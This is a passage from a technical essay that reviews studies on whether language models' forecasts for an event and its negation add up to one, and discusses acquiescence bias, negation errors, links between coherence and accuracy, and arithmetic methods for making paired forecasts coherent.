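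It isn't clear that the forecasts were too high, because 14 YES outcomes in 31 questions are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 29% to 62%. The thousand forecasts don't narrow this range, since they all concern the same 31 events. The paper reports a t-statistic of 86.2 for the difference from 50%, but that figure seems to come from comparing the average with 0.5 instead of 50, and the correct value is about 11. Pratt and colleagues found the opposite tendency in PaLM 2, which rated most events unlikely.

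A later study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), at first looks like evidence against acquiescence. Braun gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. When the English questions changed from two options to yes or no, the number of answers meaning "void" or its equivalent rose by between 31% and 203%. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

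The published counts can also be used to compare "yes" answers to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The questions are nearly complementary, so a consistent model's shares of "yes" answers should add to about 100%. These are the shares for the English texts, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Gap |
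| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +26 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 |

By this standard, four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. In Polish all five gaps were positive, and in German they were mixed.

The discrepancy comes from Braun's baseline. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of answers to the neutral version that meant "void". Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 1,390 times, 190% more than its 479 neutral-version answers meaning "void". But it gave 2,915 neutral-version answers meaning "valid", so a consistent model would have answered "no" about twice as often as it did. The neutral version also always listed the option meaning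 "valid" first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the count of "valid" answers.

I therefore read Braun's English results as weak evidence for acquiescence rather than against it. They concern one-word answers from older models, and some of the excess may come from misreading "disagree". But misreading can't explain Llama 3.3 70B's answers, because a model that overlooked the "dis" would have answered "yes" to that question about 38% of the time, and Llama did so 92% of the time.

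Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule out flattery of the user, another kind of agreeableness. They changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "a close friend", and the answers moved by less than 2 points. Flattery is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model could still give a higher probability to whichever outcome the question mentions, no matter whom it concerns.

They also compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The gap rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points, and fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points. This training can evidently create a lean or reduce one, so the lean is not a fixed property of language models. (Two of the untrained Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, which makes their figures less reliable.)

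### Evidence for the stated outcome

A model might also overestimate both outcomes because each question leads it to draw on different evidence. For example, it might draw on evidence about a treaty's supporters when asked whether the treaty will pass, and about its opponents when asked whether it will fail. Psychologists have long suggested something similar about people.

News articles can change forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten excerpts from articles published before each question opened. One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered NO with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and the slowness of policy. After reading headlines that suggested such tariffs were "likely",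 it wrongly answered YES with a confidence of 0.65. On a question about the S&P 500, recent stories about record highs changed a correct NO to an incorrect YES.

These examples support only part of the explanation. Coverage of a possible event tends to focus on it happening, so news may well raise the forecast for the event. But if the model reads the same articles when it answers the negation, its forecast there should fall by as much, and the gap stays at zero. The gap is positive only if each wording brings out evidence in its own favour. Karkar and Chopra did not ask negated questions. In their third example, news turned a correct YES into an incorrect NO, because the model mistook an academic programme called MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show.

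Small differences in evidence could still produce large gaps. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, adding one favourable sentence instead of an unfavourable one moved GPT-5.4's answers by about 20 points. If two searches differ by a single influential article, the two forecasts could easily be that far apart. The gap could have either sign, and it would vary from run to run if the searches did, much like the noise in GPT-5.1's forecasts.

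However, search cannot fully explain the gaps, since Cho and Koshiyama's models had them without it. The explanations given with the answers do not obviously show one-sided attention either. In the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave 72% to passing and 20% to not passing, but it cited the student's attendance and review, as well as the unfamiliar topics, in both explanations. The two probabilities sum to 92%, an exception to GPT-5.4's usual positive gap.

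Yuan and colleagues ask GPT-5.1 for one to five reasons on each side, which should discourage it from considering only one. But their output format puts the probability before the reasons. If the model fills in the fields in that order, the reasons could affect the probability only if the model had already considered them in its reasoning before answering.

### Misreading "not"

Older language models often ignored negation. When Asher and Bhar (2024) tested models from 2018 and 2019 in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, the models completed both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a" and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a" with "school". After general training on text, BERT, one of these models, had almost identical internal representations of "there was a red car" and "there was no red car". After further training on question answering, the larger BERT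 model had clearly separate representations of the two and answered simple yes/no questions about such sentences without error.

The same paper offers a proof that language models must mishandle negation. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings of text. Since some of that probability goes to other strings, a sentence and its negation must together receive less than one.

The proof is correct about the probability of producing a sentence, but that probability is not a forecast. A model might be equally likely to write "it will rain" and "it will not rain", and much more likely to write something unrelated, yet still state 70% and 30% when asked how likely each outcome is. The calculation from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" also avoids the problem, because it divides by their sum. Asher and Bhar themselves observe that the problem disappears in a task with only two possible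 answers.

Recent models still make errors that look like misreadings. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B gave a statement and its exact negation probabilities on the same side of 50% in 57 of 480 cases. This happens whenever a model overlooks "not", but also whenever it strongly agrees with both statements. The two causes are hard to tell apart when the original statement is likely, because both produce two high probabilities. When it is unlikely, overlooking "not" produces two low probabilities, while agreement still produces two high ones.

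The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares questions such as "Is it false that ...?" with "Is it not correct that ...?" The second form can sound like an invitation to agree that the statement is correct, so a "yes" may mean the opposite of what it literally says. In forecasting, "Won't the government fall?" has the same problem, since many people who expected it to fall would say yes. Questions with "fail to" are clear about what YES means, but a hurried reader may see "government" and "fail" and answer about the government falling. That is the right event for "Will the government fail to stay in power?" but the wrong one for "Will the government fail to fall?"

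### Expecting no change, or just saying no

Most dramatic events that people ask about do not happen by the deadline. A model could learn from this that governments, prices and laws usually stay roughly as they are, which would not move the sum of the two probabilities away from one. It could instead learn that forecasting questions usually resolve NO, which would lower its probabilities for both the event and its negation, so that they sum to less than one.

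A model that tends to answer NO would look skilful on an ordinary benchmark. If an event has a 10% chance and the model forecasts 5%, its expected Brier score barely rises. But if it also lowers its forecast for the negation from 90% to 70%, the expected score on that question rises from 0.09 to 0.13. This tendency fits GPT-5.1's lower accuracy on negated questions, but not its average gap, which is slightly positive. The tendency could still exist on some questions and be outweighed by others.

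Karkar and Chopra's tariff example looks more like an expectation of no change than a habit of saying NO. The model that answered NO when given no news cited precedent and policy friction. Those are reasons to expect tariffs to stay lower, so they would also support a YES to the negation. This is only suggestive, because a model's written reasons aren't always the real cause of its answer. Among Cho and Koshiyama's 16 models, only the two larger Claude models had the negative gaps that a habit of saying NO would produce. A general reluctance to give high numbers would produce the same gaps on those scenarios.

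### What people do

Psychologists have studied these errors in people for decades. The most influential account of complements is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

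s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The probability of A rather than B and the probability of B rather than A have the same denominator, so they add to one even if the support is biased. For three or more exclusive outcomes, the theory predicts a total above one when people judge each outcome against "anything else", because that vague alternative brings less to mind than the specific outcomes it contains.

Later experiments found exceptions for complements. In 1999, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported that when people knew little about the things they were comparing, their probabilities for the two complementary answers could add to less than one. Someone who has no idea which of two liquids freezes at a higher temperature may find little support for either answer and give both a low probability.

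GPT-5.1's forecasts follow the original pattern fairly closely. Yuan and colleagues also divided some questions into three or more exclusive outcomes. The shrinking test gives these sets an average total of about 128%, compared with 103% for complement pairs. Averaging ten runs reduced the sets' squared error only from 0.224 to 0.176. By the same calculation as before, about three-quarters of the error persists, compared with 15% for complement pairs. The model's most systematic failure of additivity therefore appears when there are several alternatives, and a test limited to questions and their negations would largely miss it.

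Besides support theory, a pull towards 50% could explain this pattern. If a model moves every forecast a fraction h of the way towards 50%, its forecasts for n exclusive outcomes add to 1 + h(n/2 − 1). The total is still one for a complement pair, where n is 2, but with four outcomes a pull of 28% gives a total of 128%.

The two main statistical theories of human judgement also predict that errors in judging an event and its negation cancel on average. In Fintan Costello and Paul Watts's noise theory, people judge probability by recalling examples, and they miscount each one with probability d. The average judgement for an event with underlying probability θ is then (1 − 2d)θ + d, and adding the average judgement for its negation gives one. The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu and Griffiths favour for language models, also predicts that the two judgements sum to one on average.

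Single pairs of judgements can still be far from additive under either theory. In the Bayesian sampler, a judgement based on N imagined cases has variance

Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

where β is the strength of the pull towards 50%. With N = 8, β = 1 and θ = 0.5, two independent judgements produce a typical gap of 20 points, close to the noise in GPT-5.1's forecasts, without any lean at all. The formula also implies that judgements vary most for events near 50%. Zhu and Griffiths found this in GPT-4 and three other models when they repeated each question five times, as earlier experiments had found in people.

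But the formula gives the same variance for an event and its negation, because θ(1 − θ) does not change when θ becomes 1 − θ. GPT-5.1's forecasts appear to vary considerably more on negated questions. Sampling can account for much of the noise, but the rest probably comes from how the model reads the negated question or runs its search.

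## Do larger gaps mark worse forecasts?

If there is a gap, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the gap does not show which. The evidence that models with larger gaps forecast worse is mixed. In the broadest comparison of forecasting models, larger negation violations correlated with worse Brier scores on one set of questions (0.60) and better scores on another (−0.36). No published study appears to have tested whether a model's gap on a question predicts its error on that same question.

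### The error that a gap proves

Let t be the true probability of P, so that the true probability of not-P is 1 − t. The errors of the two forecasts add up to the gap:

(p − t) + (q − (1 − t)) = p + q − 1 = g

The sizes of the two errors must therefore add to at least |g|, so at least one must be |g|/2 or more. For the pair 0.70 and 0.50, the total error is at least 0.20 whatever the truth is.

| True probability of P | Error on P | Error on not-P | Total |
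| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A gap of zero guarantees nothing, because the two errors may be equal and opposite.

By the same reasoning, the squared errors of the two forecasts must average at least g²/4. GPT-5.1's negation squared error was 0.0468, so its average squared error must be at least 0.0117. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, its Brier score averaged about 0.164 over the original and negated questions, so the gaps are enough to show that at least about 7% of that score is avoidable error. The other 93% combines errors that leave no gap with the uncertainty even a perfect forecaster would face.

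Any stronger conclusion needs assumptions about the errors. Suppose the errors in the two probabilities are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. If they sum to g, each is g/2 on average, and the expected squared error on P is g²/4 higher than it would be with no gap. At GPT-5.1's typical gap of 28 points on market questions, the increase is about 0.02, which is small next to its Brier score of 0.145 on those questions.

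### What gaps prove about calibration

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much miscalibration one can prove from a model's answers without knowing the outcomes. The simplest result uses the average gap, which is zero for calibrated forecasts of complement pairs. An average gap of 3 points, roughly GPT-5.1's, therefore proves that the forecasts miss the true frequencies by at least 1.5 points on average.

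Individual gaps prove less miscalibration than their size suggests. In one of Kato's examples, a model gives four pairs of forecasts for P and not-P equally often: 0 and 0.50, 1 and 0.50, 0 and 0.75, and 1 and 0.25. Half the average gap is 18.75 points, but the average miscalibration per forecast can be as low as 6.25 points. This is the case if P happens exactly when the model gives it a probability of 1. All the forecasts for P are then perfect, and the forecasts of 0.50 for not-P are calibrated because half of those negations come true. Only the forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25 are off, by 25 points each. An audit that reported half the average gap as the miscalibration per forecast would therefore claim three times what can be proved from the answers.

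Kato also proves that a gap can never show that the forecasts for one particular question are miscalibrated. Whatever the answers, the forecasts for P could be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the forecasts for not-P. This is probably the method's most important limit for someone who only wants to know about P.

Extra information about the events can remove this limit. Li and colleagues asked about three labels of which exactly one applied, so a third of the statements "the label is X" had to be true. Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave those statements an average probability of 38.0%, which is 4.7 points too high. It overestimated the negated statements by only 0.7 points, so most of its average gap of 5.4 points came from the plain statements rather than the negated ones. Forecasters rarely know in advance what share of their questions will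 resolve YES, so this method is hard to apply to elections or wars.

### Comparing forecasting models

Paleka and colleagues tested whether less consistent forecasters are also less accurate. They built 15 forecasters from eight models, running most of the models both with and without written reasoning. For each of their ten consistency checks, they correlated the forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

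They did this with both of their measures of violation. One is the arbitrage metric V. The other is the frequentist metric, which for a complement pair is:

v = |g| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0 or 1. For small gaps, v is approximately √(2V), so the two metrics rank individual pairs almost identically. Their averages can differ because a few very large violations dominate an average of V much more than an average of v.

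The table shows all the correlations. I added the second column, which shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

| Rule checked | Always 50% | Platforms, V | Platforms, v | News, V | News, v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrases get equal probabilities | Passes | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
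| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Passes | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| P(A and B) is within its limits | Passes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| P(A or B) is within its limits | Passes | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Law of total probability | Passes | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
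| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same rule for three events | Fails | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | Fails | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The negation check predicts forecast accuracy fairly well on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where larger gaps tend to go with worse forecasts. It is among the worst checks on questions written from news articles, where the correlation reverses and larger gaps tend to go with better forecasts.

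These correlations cover at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. If all 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.10 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.60 and from −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. The true uncertainty is larger, since the same model with and without reasoning is hardly two independent forecasters. The results are compatible with a modest positive relationship on both sets of questions, or with none on the news set.

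Excluding very poor forecasters seems fair. The researchers explain that these models, such as the smallest Llama model without reasoning, would have inflated the correlations. Dropping them also narrows the range of accuracy, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the reported correlations may be too low for a comparison that includes weak models.

General ability is a more serious problem. A more capable model may be both more accurate and more consistent, even if consistency has no specific connection to forecasting. Paleka and colleagues checked this using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The models' error rates on its college-level questions had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The exam involves no forecasting, yet it predicted accuracy about as well as the negation check on one set of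 questions and better on the other.

The paper does not report how closely negation violations correlate with exam errors, so it is unclear how much the negation check adds to the exam in predicting forecast accuracy. If that correlation were 0.8, the correlation between negation violations and the Brier score would fall from 0.60 to 0.32 after adjusting for exam performance.

### Why the negation check may reward hedging

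The second column of the table may explain the reversal. On the news questions, the three individual checks that a constant forecast of 50% fails have correlations between 0.63 and 0.77. Of the seven checks it passes, all but the rule for "A and B" have correlations between −0.36 and 0.30. The pattern is weaker on the platform questions, though the two conditional-probability checks also have strong correlations there.

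Hedging could produce this pattern. If a model moves all its forecasts halfway to 50%, every complement gap halves and its squared gaps fall by three-quarters. Its forecasts may also become less accurate. A calibrated forecaster that always gives 90% or 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and moving those forecasts to 70% and 30% worsens the score to 0.13. In a group of models that differ mainly in how much they hedge, the ones with the smallest gaps could easily be the least accurate.

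A model that gives 50% to A, to B given A, and to both happening fails the conditional-probability check, because the probability of both should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Its arbitrage metric is about 0.07, seven times the threshold for failure. The correlation of 0.92 for this check is the highest of the 40 for individual checks, so it probably makes the check look somewhat better than it is, but the other three correlations for the same rule are all at least 0.69.

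Hedging is only a possible explanation, because the paper does not report how far each model's forecasts were from 50%. The released forecasts would allow a direct test.

### Share prices and invented records

Andrews and Sarkar found a much closer relationship on their questions about stock returns. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between the guaranteed betting profit and the Brier score was 0.91, so the more coherent models were generally more accurate.

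This profit covers all 14 events together, so the correlation is not specific to complement pairs. Accuracy also varied little between models, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied about a hundredfold. The researchers could distinguish the accuracy of two models in only 32 of 105 comparisons.

Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because incoherence itself lowers accuracy. Mistral Small 3.2's average profit of 0.20 means that at least one of its 14 forecasts was typically off by 20 points, which adds at least 0.003 to its average Brier score. If it instead gave each of the four bins about 45% and each bin's negation about 55%, all eight of those forecasts would be off by 20 points, adding about 0.023, which is more than the whole range of scores among the 15 models. So incoherence may have directly made the worst models less accurate, and need not have been a sign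 of poor judgment about stocks.

Several models also had training data that extended past the test dates. Memorized returns would make a model's forecasts both coherent and accurate. Memorization seems unlikely to explain much, because the prompts concealed the companies' names, but Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge it may have affected the accuracy scores.

Figures from Potash allow another rough comparison, across seven models answering questions about invented records. Average error against the exact answer has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the mismatch under the law of total probability, and about 0.58 with the mismatch on the check that probabilities sum to one. With only seven models, the second correlation could easily be chance. But Paleka and colleagues also found, using conditional probabilities, that the harder rule was the better guide to accuracy.

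### Comparing questions within one model

Knowing that inconsistent models are less accurate does not help someone who uses a single model decide which of its answers to distrust.

The closest evidence comes from Potash, who compared each direct answer with the probability implied by the same model's other answers. In all seven models, direct answers tended to have larger errors when the mismatch was larger. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were off by an average of 0.41 in log-odds when its two estimates nearly agreed, and by 1.68 when they were far apart. If the right answer were 50%, those errors would mean answers of about 60% and 84%.

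Potash points out that part of this relationship is mechanical. The mismatch is the difference between the direct answer's error and the implied answer's error, so a large mismatch requires a large error in at least one of them. If the two errors were independent and equally large on average, this alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. This effect probably contributes little for GPT-6.1 Sol, because its average mismatch was only 0.08 against an average error of 0.34, which means its two estimates mostly shared the same error.

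The mix of questions probably better explains GPT-6.1 Sol's high correlation. Each correlation used 130 comparisons, 50 from questions that stated every probability and 80 from questions with vague descriptions such as "usually". Across the models, the average error was 0.09 on the exact questions and 0.69 on the vague ones, and mismatches were also smaller on the exact questions. If every vague question had a larger mismatch and a larger error than every exact one, the rank correlation would be 0.71 even if mismatch and error were unrelated within each kind. Users can already see whether a question gives exact numbers, so the useful figure would be the correlation within each kind, which Potash does not report.

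Even a reliable warning would leave the user with two conflicting estimates. When Gemini's two estimates differed widely, the implied probability was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku it was closer only 28% of the time, so replacing the direct answer with it would usually have made the forecast worse.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for complement pairs. They compared gaps on 100 language questions with disagreement among the 100 people who had labelled each one. When they calculated Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from the words "yes" and "no", its gaps tended to be larger on questions that people disagreed about more (a rank correlation of 0.45). For Jev the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. This evidence is indirect because disagreement among people measures a question's ambiguity rather than a model's error, and because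 the task was classifying sentences rather than forecasting.

The sizes of the two systems' gaps were also only weakly correlated (0.18), although their probabilities for the original statements were strongly correlated (0.87). The size of a gap therefore seems to depend more on the system than on the question, which is a reason not to use one model's gaps to find questions that are hard for forecasters in general.

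### Predictable changes of mind

Other measures of consistency may detect errors that complement pairs miss. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models change their minds in a predictable direction as they reason. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so its current forecast should not predict the direction of the next change. The researchers fit a straight line:

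change in forecast = β₁ × initial forecast + β₀ + error

A positive score (β₁) means that reasoning tends to push forecasts further in the direction they already leaned. Suppose a model's forecasts that start at 70% end at 78% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 22%. The changes, +8 and −8 points, differ by 16 points, and the starting forecasts differ by 40, so the score is 16/40 = 0.4.

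He et al. found positive scores across many models and prompts, and report that higher scores were associated with worse Brier scores on resolved questions. The complement gap would not reveal the problem if, for example, the model moved P from 70% to 78% and not-P from 30% to 22%, because the two probabilities sum to one before and after the change.

A score can be positive even when reasoning improved the forecasts. For example, if a model's first answers were too close to 50%, moving them further from 50% would make them more accurate and also give a score above zero. Like a gap, a positive score shows that two sets of forecasts are inconsistent, but not which set to trust.

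### The missing test

Yuan and colleagues already have the data to test whether GPT-5.1's direct forecast for P is less accurate when the gap is larger. Their data include ten forecasts for each of nearly 1,600 resolved questions and ten for each question's negation.

A correlation between gaps and Brier scores across all questions would be misleading, so researchers should analyse market and dataset questions separately. GPT-5.1's gaps are much larger on market questions, yet its Brier score is lower on them (0.1451 against 0.1582). This does not show that gaps are harmless, because market questions may be easier to predict.

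They would also have to allow for how uncertain the events in each group are. A perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance and about 0.05 on an event with a 95% chance. Gaps also tend to be larger near 50%, at least for Jev. Larger gaps could therefore go with worse scores even if they were not a sign of error. Comparing the model's score with that of a good reference forecast on the same question, such as the market price, would remove most of this effect.

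Researchers can use the ten runs to distinguish two uses of the gap. If they calculate the gap and the error from the same run, an unusually high forecast for P will increase both. A large gap could still help a user by warning that this particular answer is a fluke and that it would be better to ask again. If researchers calculate the gap from some runs and the error from others, and the two are still related, that would show that the model has lasting trouble with the question.

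Even this data set may be too small. Under the assumptions above, a gap of 28 points raises the expected squared error by about 0.02. But a forecast of 70% scores either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the outcome, and this variation makes such a small difference hard to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between questions with large and small gaps would require about 1,300 questions in each group. Scoring the forecasts against market prices instead of outcomes would reduce this to about 330 in each group, if the prices typically differed from the forecasts by 10 points. The test set has 243 market questions in total.

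A more practical test would be to treat the market price as the true probability and check whether the model's forecasts are further from it when the gap is large. This would avoid the noise of single outcomes and could be done before the questions resolve. But the market may be wrong, perhaps on the same confusing questions that produce large gaps.

### Coherence as a sign of skill in people

Researchers have used coherence to pick out good human forecasters for more than a decade. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people for probabilities of several logically related events. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to the people whose answers had needed less adjustment. In two studies, the resulting group forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.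 Only part of that gain came from using coherence as a sign of skill, because adjusting the answers also improved the forecasts.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) applied a similar idea to nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. It gave less weight to people whose answers were further from coherent. With so many people, even a weak relationship between coherence and accuracy can improve the group forecast, an advantage that a comparison of at most 14 forecasters, built from eight language models, doesn't have.

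Some studies of individuals also link coherence with accuracy. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave superforecasters laboratory tests of coherence and found that they did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Coherence and Accuracy in Probability Judgments* (2022), Zhu, Newall and colleagues asked poker novices, occasional players and experts for probabilities in poker hands, where the right answer can be calculated. More coherent people were also more accurate, both between the groups and among individuals. Some earlier studies had found no such relationship, which Zhu and colleagues attribute partly to low statistical power.

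They explain this with the sampling theory that Zhu and Griffiths applied to language models. In this theory, people who imagine more cases before they answer give less noisy probabilities, which are therefore more coherent and more accurate. For an event with an underlying probability of 50%, imagining 32 cases instead of 8 cuts the typical gap from 20 points to 12 (with β, the strength of the pull towards 50%, set to 1). Similarly, when Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, both its gaps and its Brier score fell.

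If this is the main reason coherence marks skill in people, the complement gap should be a good sign of careless or noisy forecasting but a poor sign of missing knowledge. It should also work best alongside other checks. Karvetski and colleagues suggest using related questions to deal with people who say 50% when they have no idea. Such a person passes every complement check but fails a check with three exclusive outcomes, because their probabilities sum to 150%.

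## Repairs that adjust only the numbers

Simple arithmetic can make the forecasts for an event and its negation sum to one, with no new evidence or reasoning from the model. Whether this also makes them more accurate depends on why they didn't sum to one. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts this way, the sums moved closer to one, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to about 0.20. The best evidence that accuracy can improve comes from people judging four mutually exclusive outcomes and from combining the forecasts of different models.

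### Four repairs of one pair

Take the pair used earlier, with 0.70 for P and 0.50 for not-P, which implies 0.50 for P.

- A plain average gives (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60.
- An average in log-odds takes the geometric mean of the two odds, 2.33 and 1. That is 1.53, or a probability of 1.53 / 2.53 = 0.604.
- Division by the sum gives 0.70 / 1.20 = 0.583.
- A weighted average trusts one wording more. With a weight of 0.75 on the direct forecast, it gives 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65.

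In each case the repaired forecast for not-P is 1 minus the repaired forecast for P. The four answers are close here, but they differ much more for unlikely events.

| Repair | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.02 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Average in log-odds | 0.604 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Division by the sum | 0.583 | 0.022 | 0.093 |
| Weight of 0.75 on the direct forecast | 0.650 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

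The last two pairs contain the same two estimates of P, 2% and 10%. In one pair 2% is the direct forecast, and in the other it is the implied one. The plain average and the log-odds average give the same result for both pairs, but division gives 2.2% when the direct forecast is 2% and 9.3% when it is 10%. Division scales the forecasts for P and its negation by the same factor, so the larger one moves by more percentage points. This is the same as taking a weighted average of the two estimates of P, where the direct forecast's weight is 1 minus the repaired probability. If the repaired probability is 2%, the direct forecast gets 98% of the weight, whether or not it is the more accurate estimate.

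Each repair exactly corrects one kind of bias towards YES. Suppose the correct probability of P is 0.70, and the model inflates its forecasts for P and not-P in the same way.

| What the model does to both forecasts | Forecasts | Plain average | Log-odds average | Division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Multiplies by 1.2 | 0.84 and 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
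| Doubles the odds | 0.82 and 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

In these examples, the wrong repair leaves an error of up to 6 points, which is smaller than the original error in the direct forecast.

Hess and Levine offer a justification for weighting the forecasts. If each forecast comes from a set of observed cases and equals the fraction in which the event happened, the estimate that makes the observations most probable weights each forecast by its number of cases. If the 0.70 came from 30 cases and the 0.50 from 10, the estimate is (21 + 5) / 40 = 0.65.

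A language model has no such case count, but the noise in its answers can be used to weight them. On ForecastBench, GPT-5.1's forecasts had a variance between runs of about 0.011 on original questions and 0.029 on negated ones. If noise were the only error, the best weight on the original question's forecast would be 0.029 / 0.040, or about 0.72. The weighted average would then have a variance of 0.008, compared with 0.010 for the plain average. But asking the original question twice and averaging the answers would give a variance of 0.0055. A second call is therefore better used to repeat the original question, unless the model has a persistent bias that the negated question would cancel.

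### What coherentizing did for human judgments

The plain average is the two-event case of a method that researchers developed for people's probability judgments. According to *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced it in 2006 as the coherent approximation principle. The method changes the stated probabilities as little as possible while making them coherent, an idea called "minimal mutilation". If someone gives four exclusive outcomes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 20 points too high. The smallest change, measured by squared distance, subtracts 5 points from each.

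*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, a 2008 paper by four of the accuracy theorem's authors, applies this idea to groups. Ordinary averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, but real experts are often incoherent and often skip questions. The paper's method removes both requirements and is nearly as simple as averaging. On real forecasting data, it had "competitive forecasting gains as compared to rival aggregation methods". This result applies to combining a panel's forecasts, so it does not show how much one person's forecasts gain from being coherent.

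An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts separates the two gains. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. They learned how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which of the 12 one person had. They then gave the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. The researchers compared these answers with probabilities they calculated with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe.

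Half of the analysts had just been trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies teach for weighing evidence. The training did not improve their accuracy. The analysts' four probabilities summed to 177% on average in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

| Answers | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts, as given | 0.23 |
| Analysts, each coherentized | 0.15 |
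| Analysts, coherentized and then averaged across all 50 | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, coherentized | 0.21 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |

(The last row follows from the four correct probabilities, 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.)

Coherentizing cut the analysts' error by 35%, and then averaging across people brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging alone would leave probabilities that sum to about 165%, so the error would be at least 0.16.

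Most of the 35% gain came from removing an obviously excessive total, since coherentizing random numbers reduced their error by about the same proportion. After the repair, a typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than someone who gave every tribe 25%. Only the group average was clearly more accurate than that. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts, which had helped in Karvetski and colleagues' studies, made the group average slightly less accurate.

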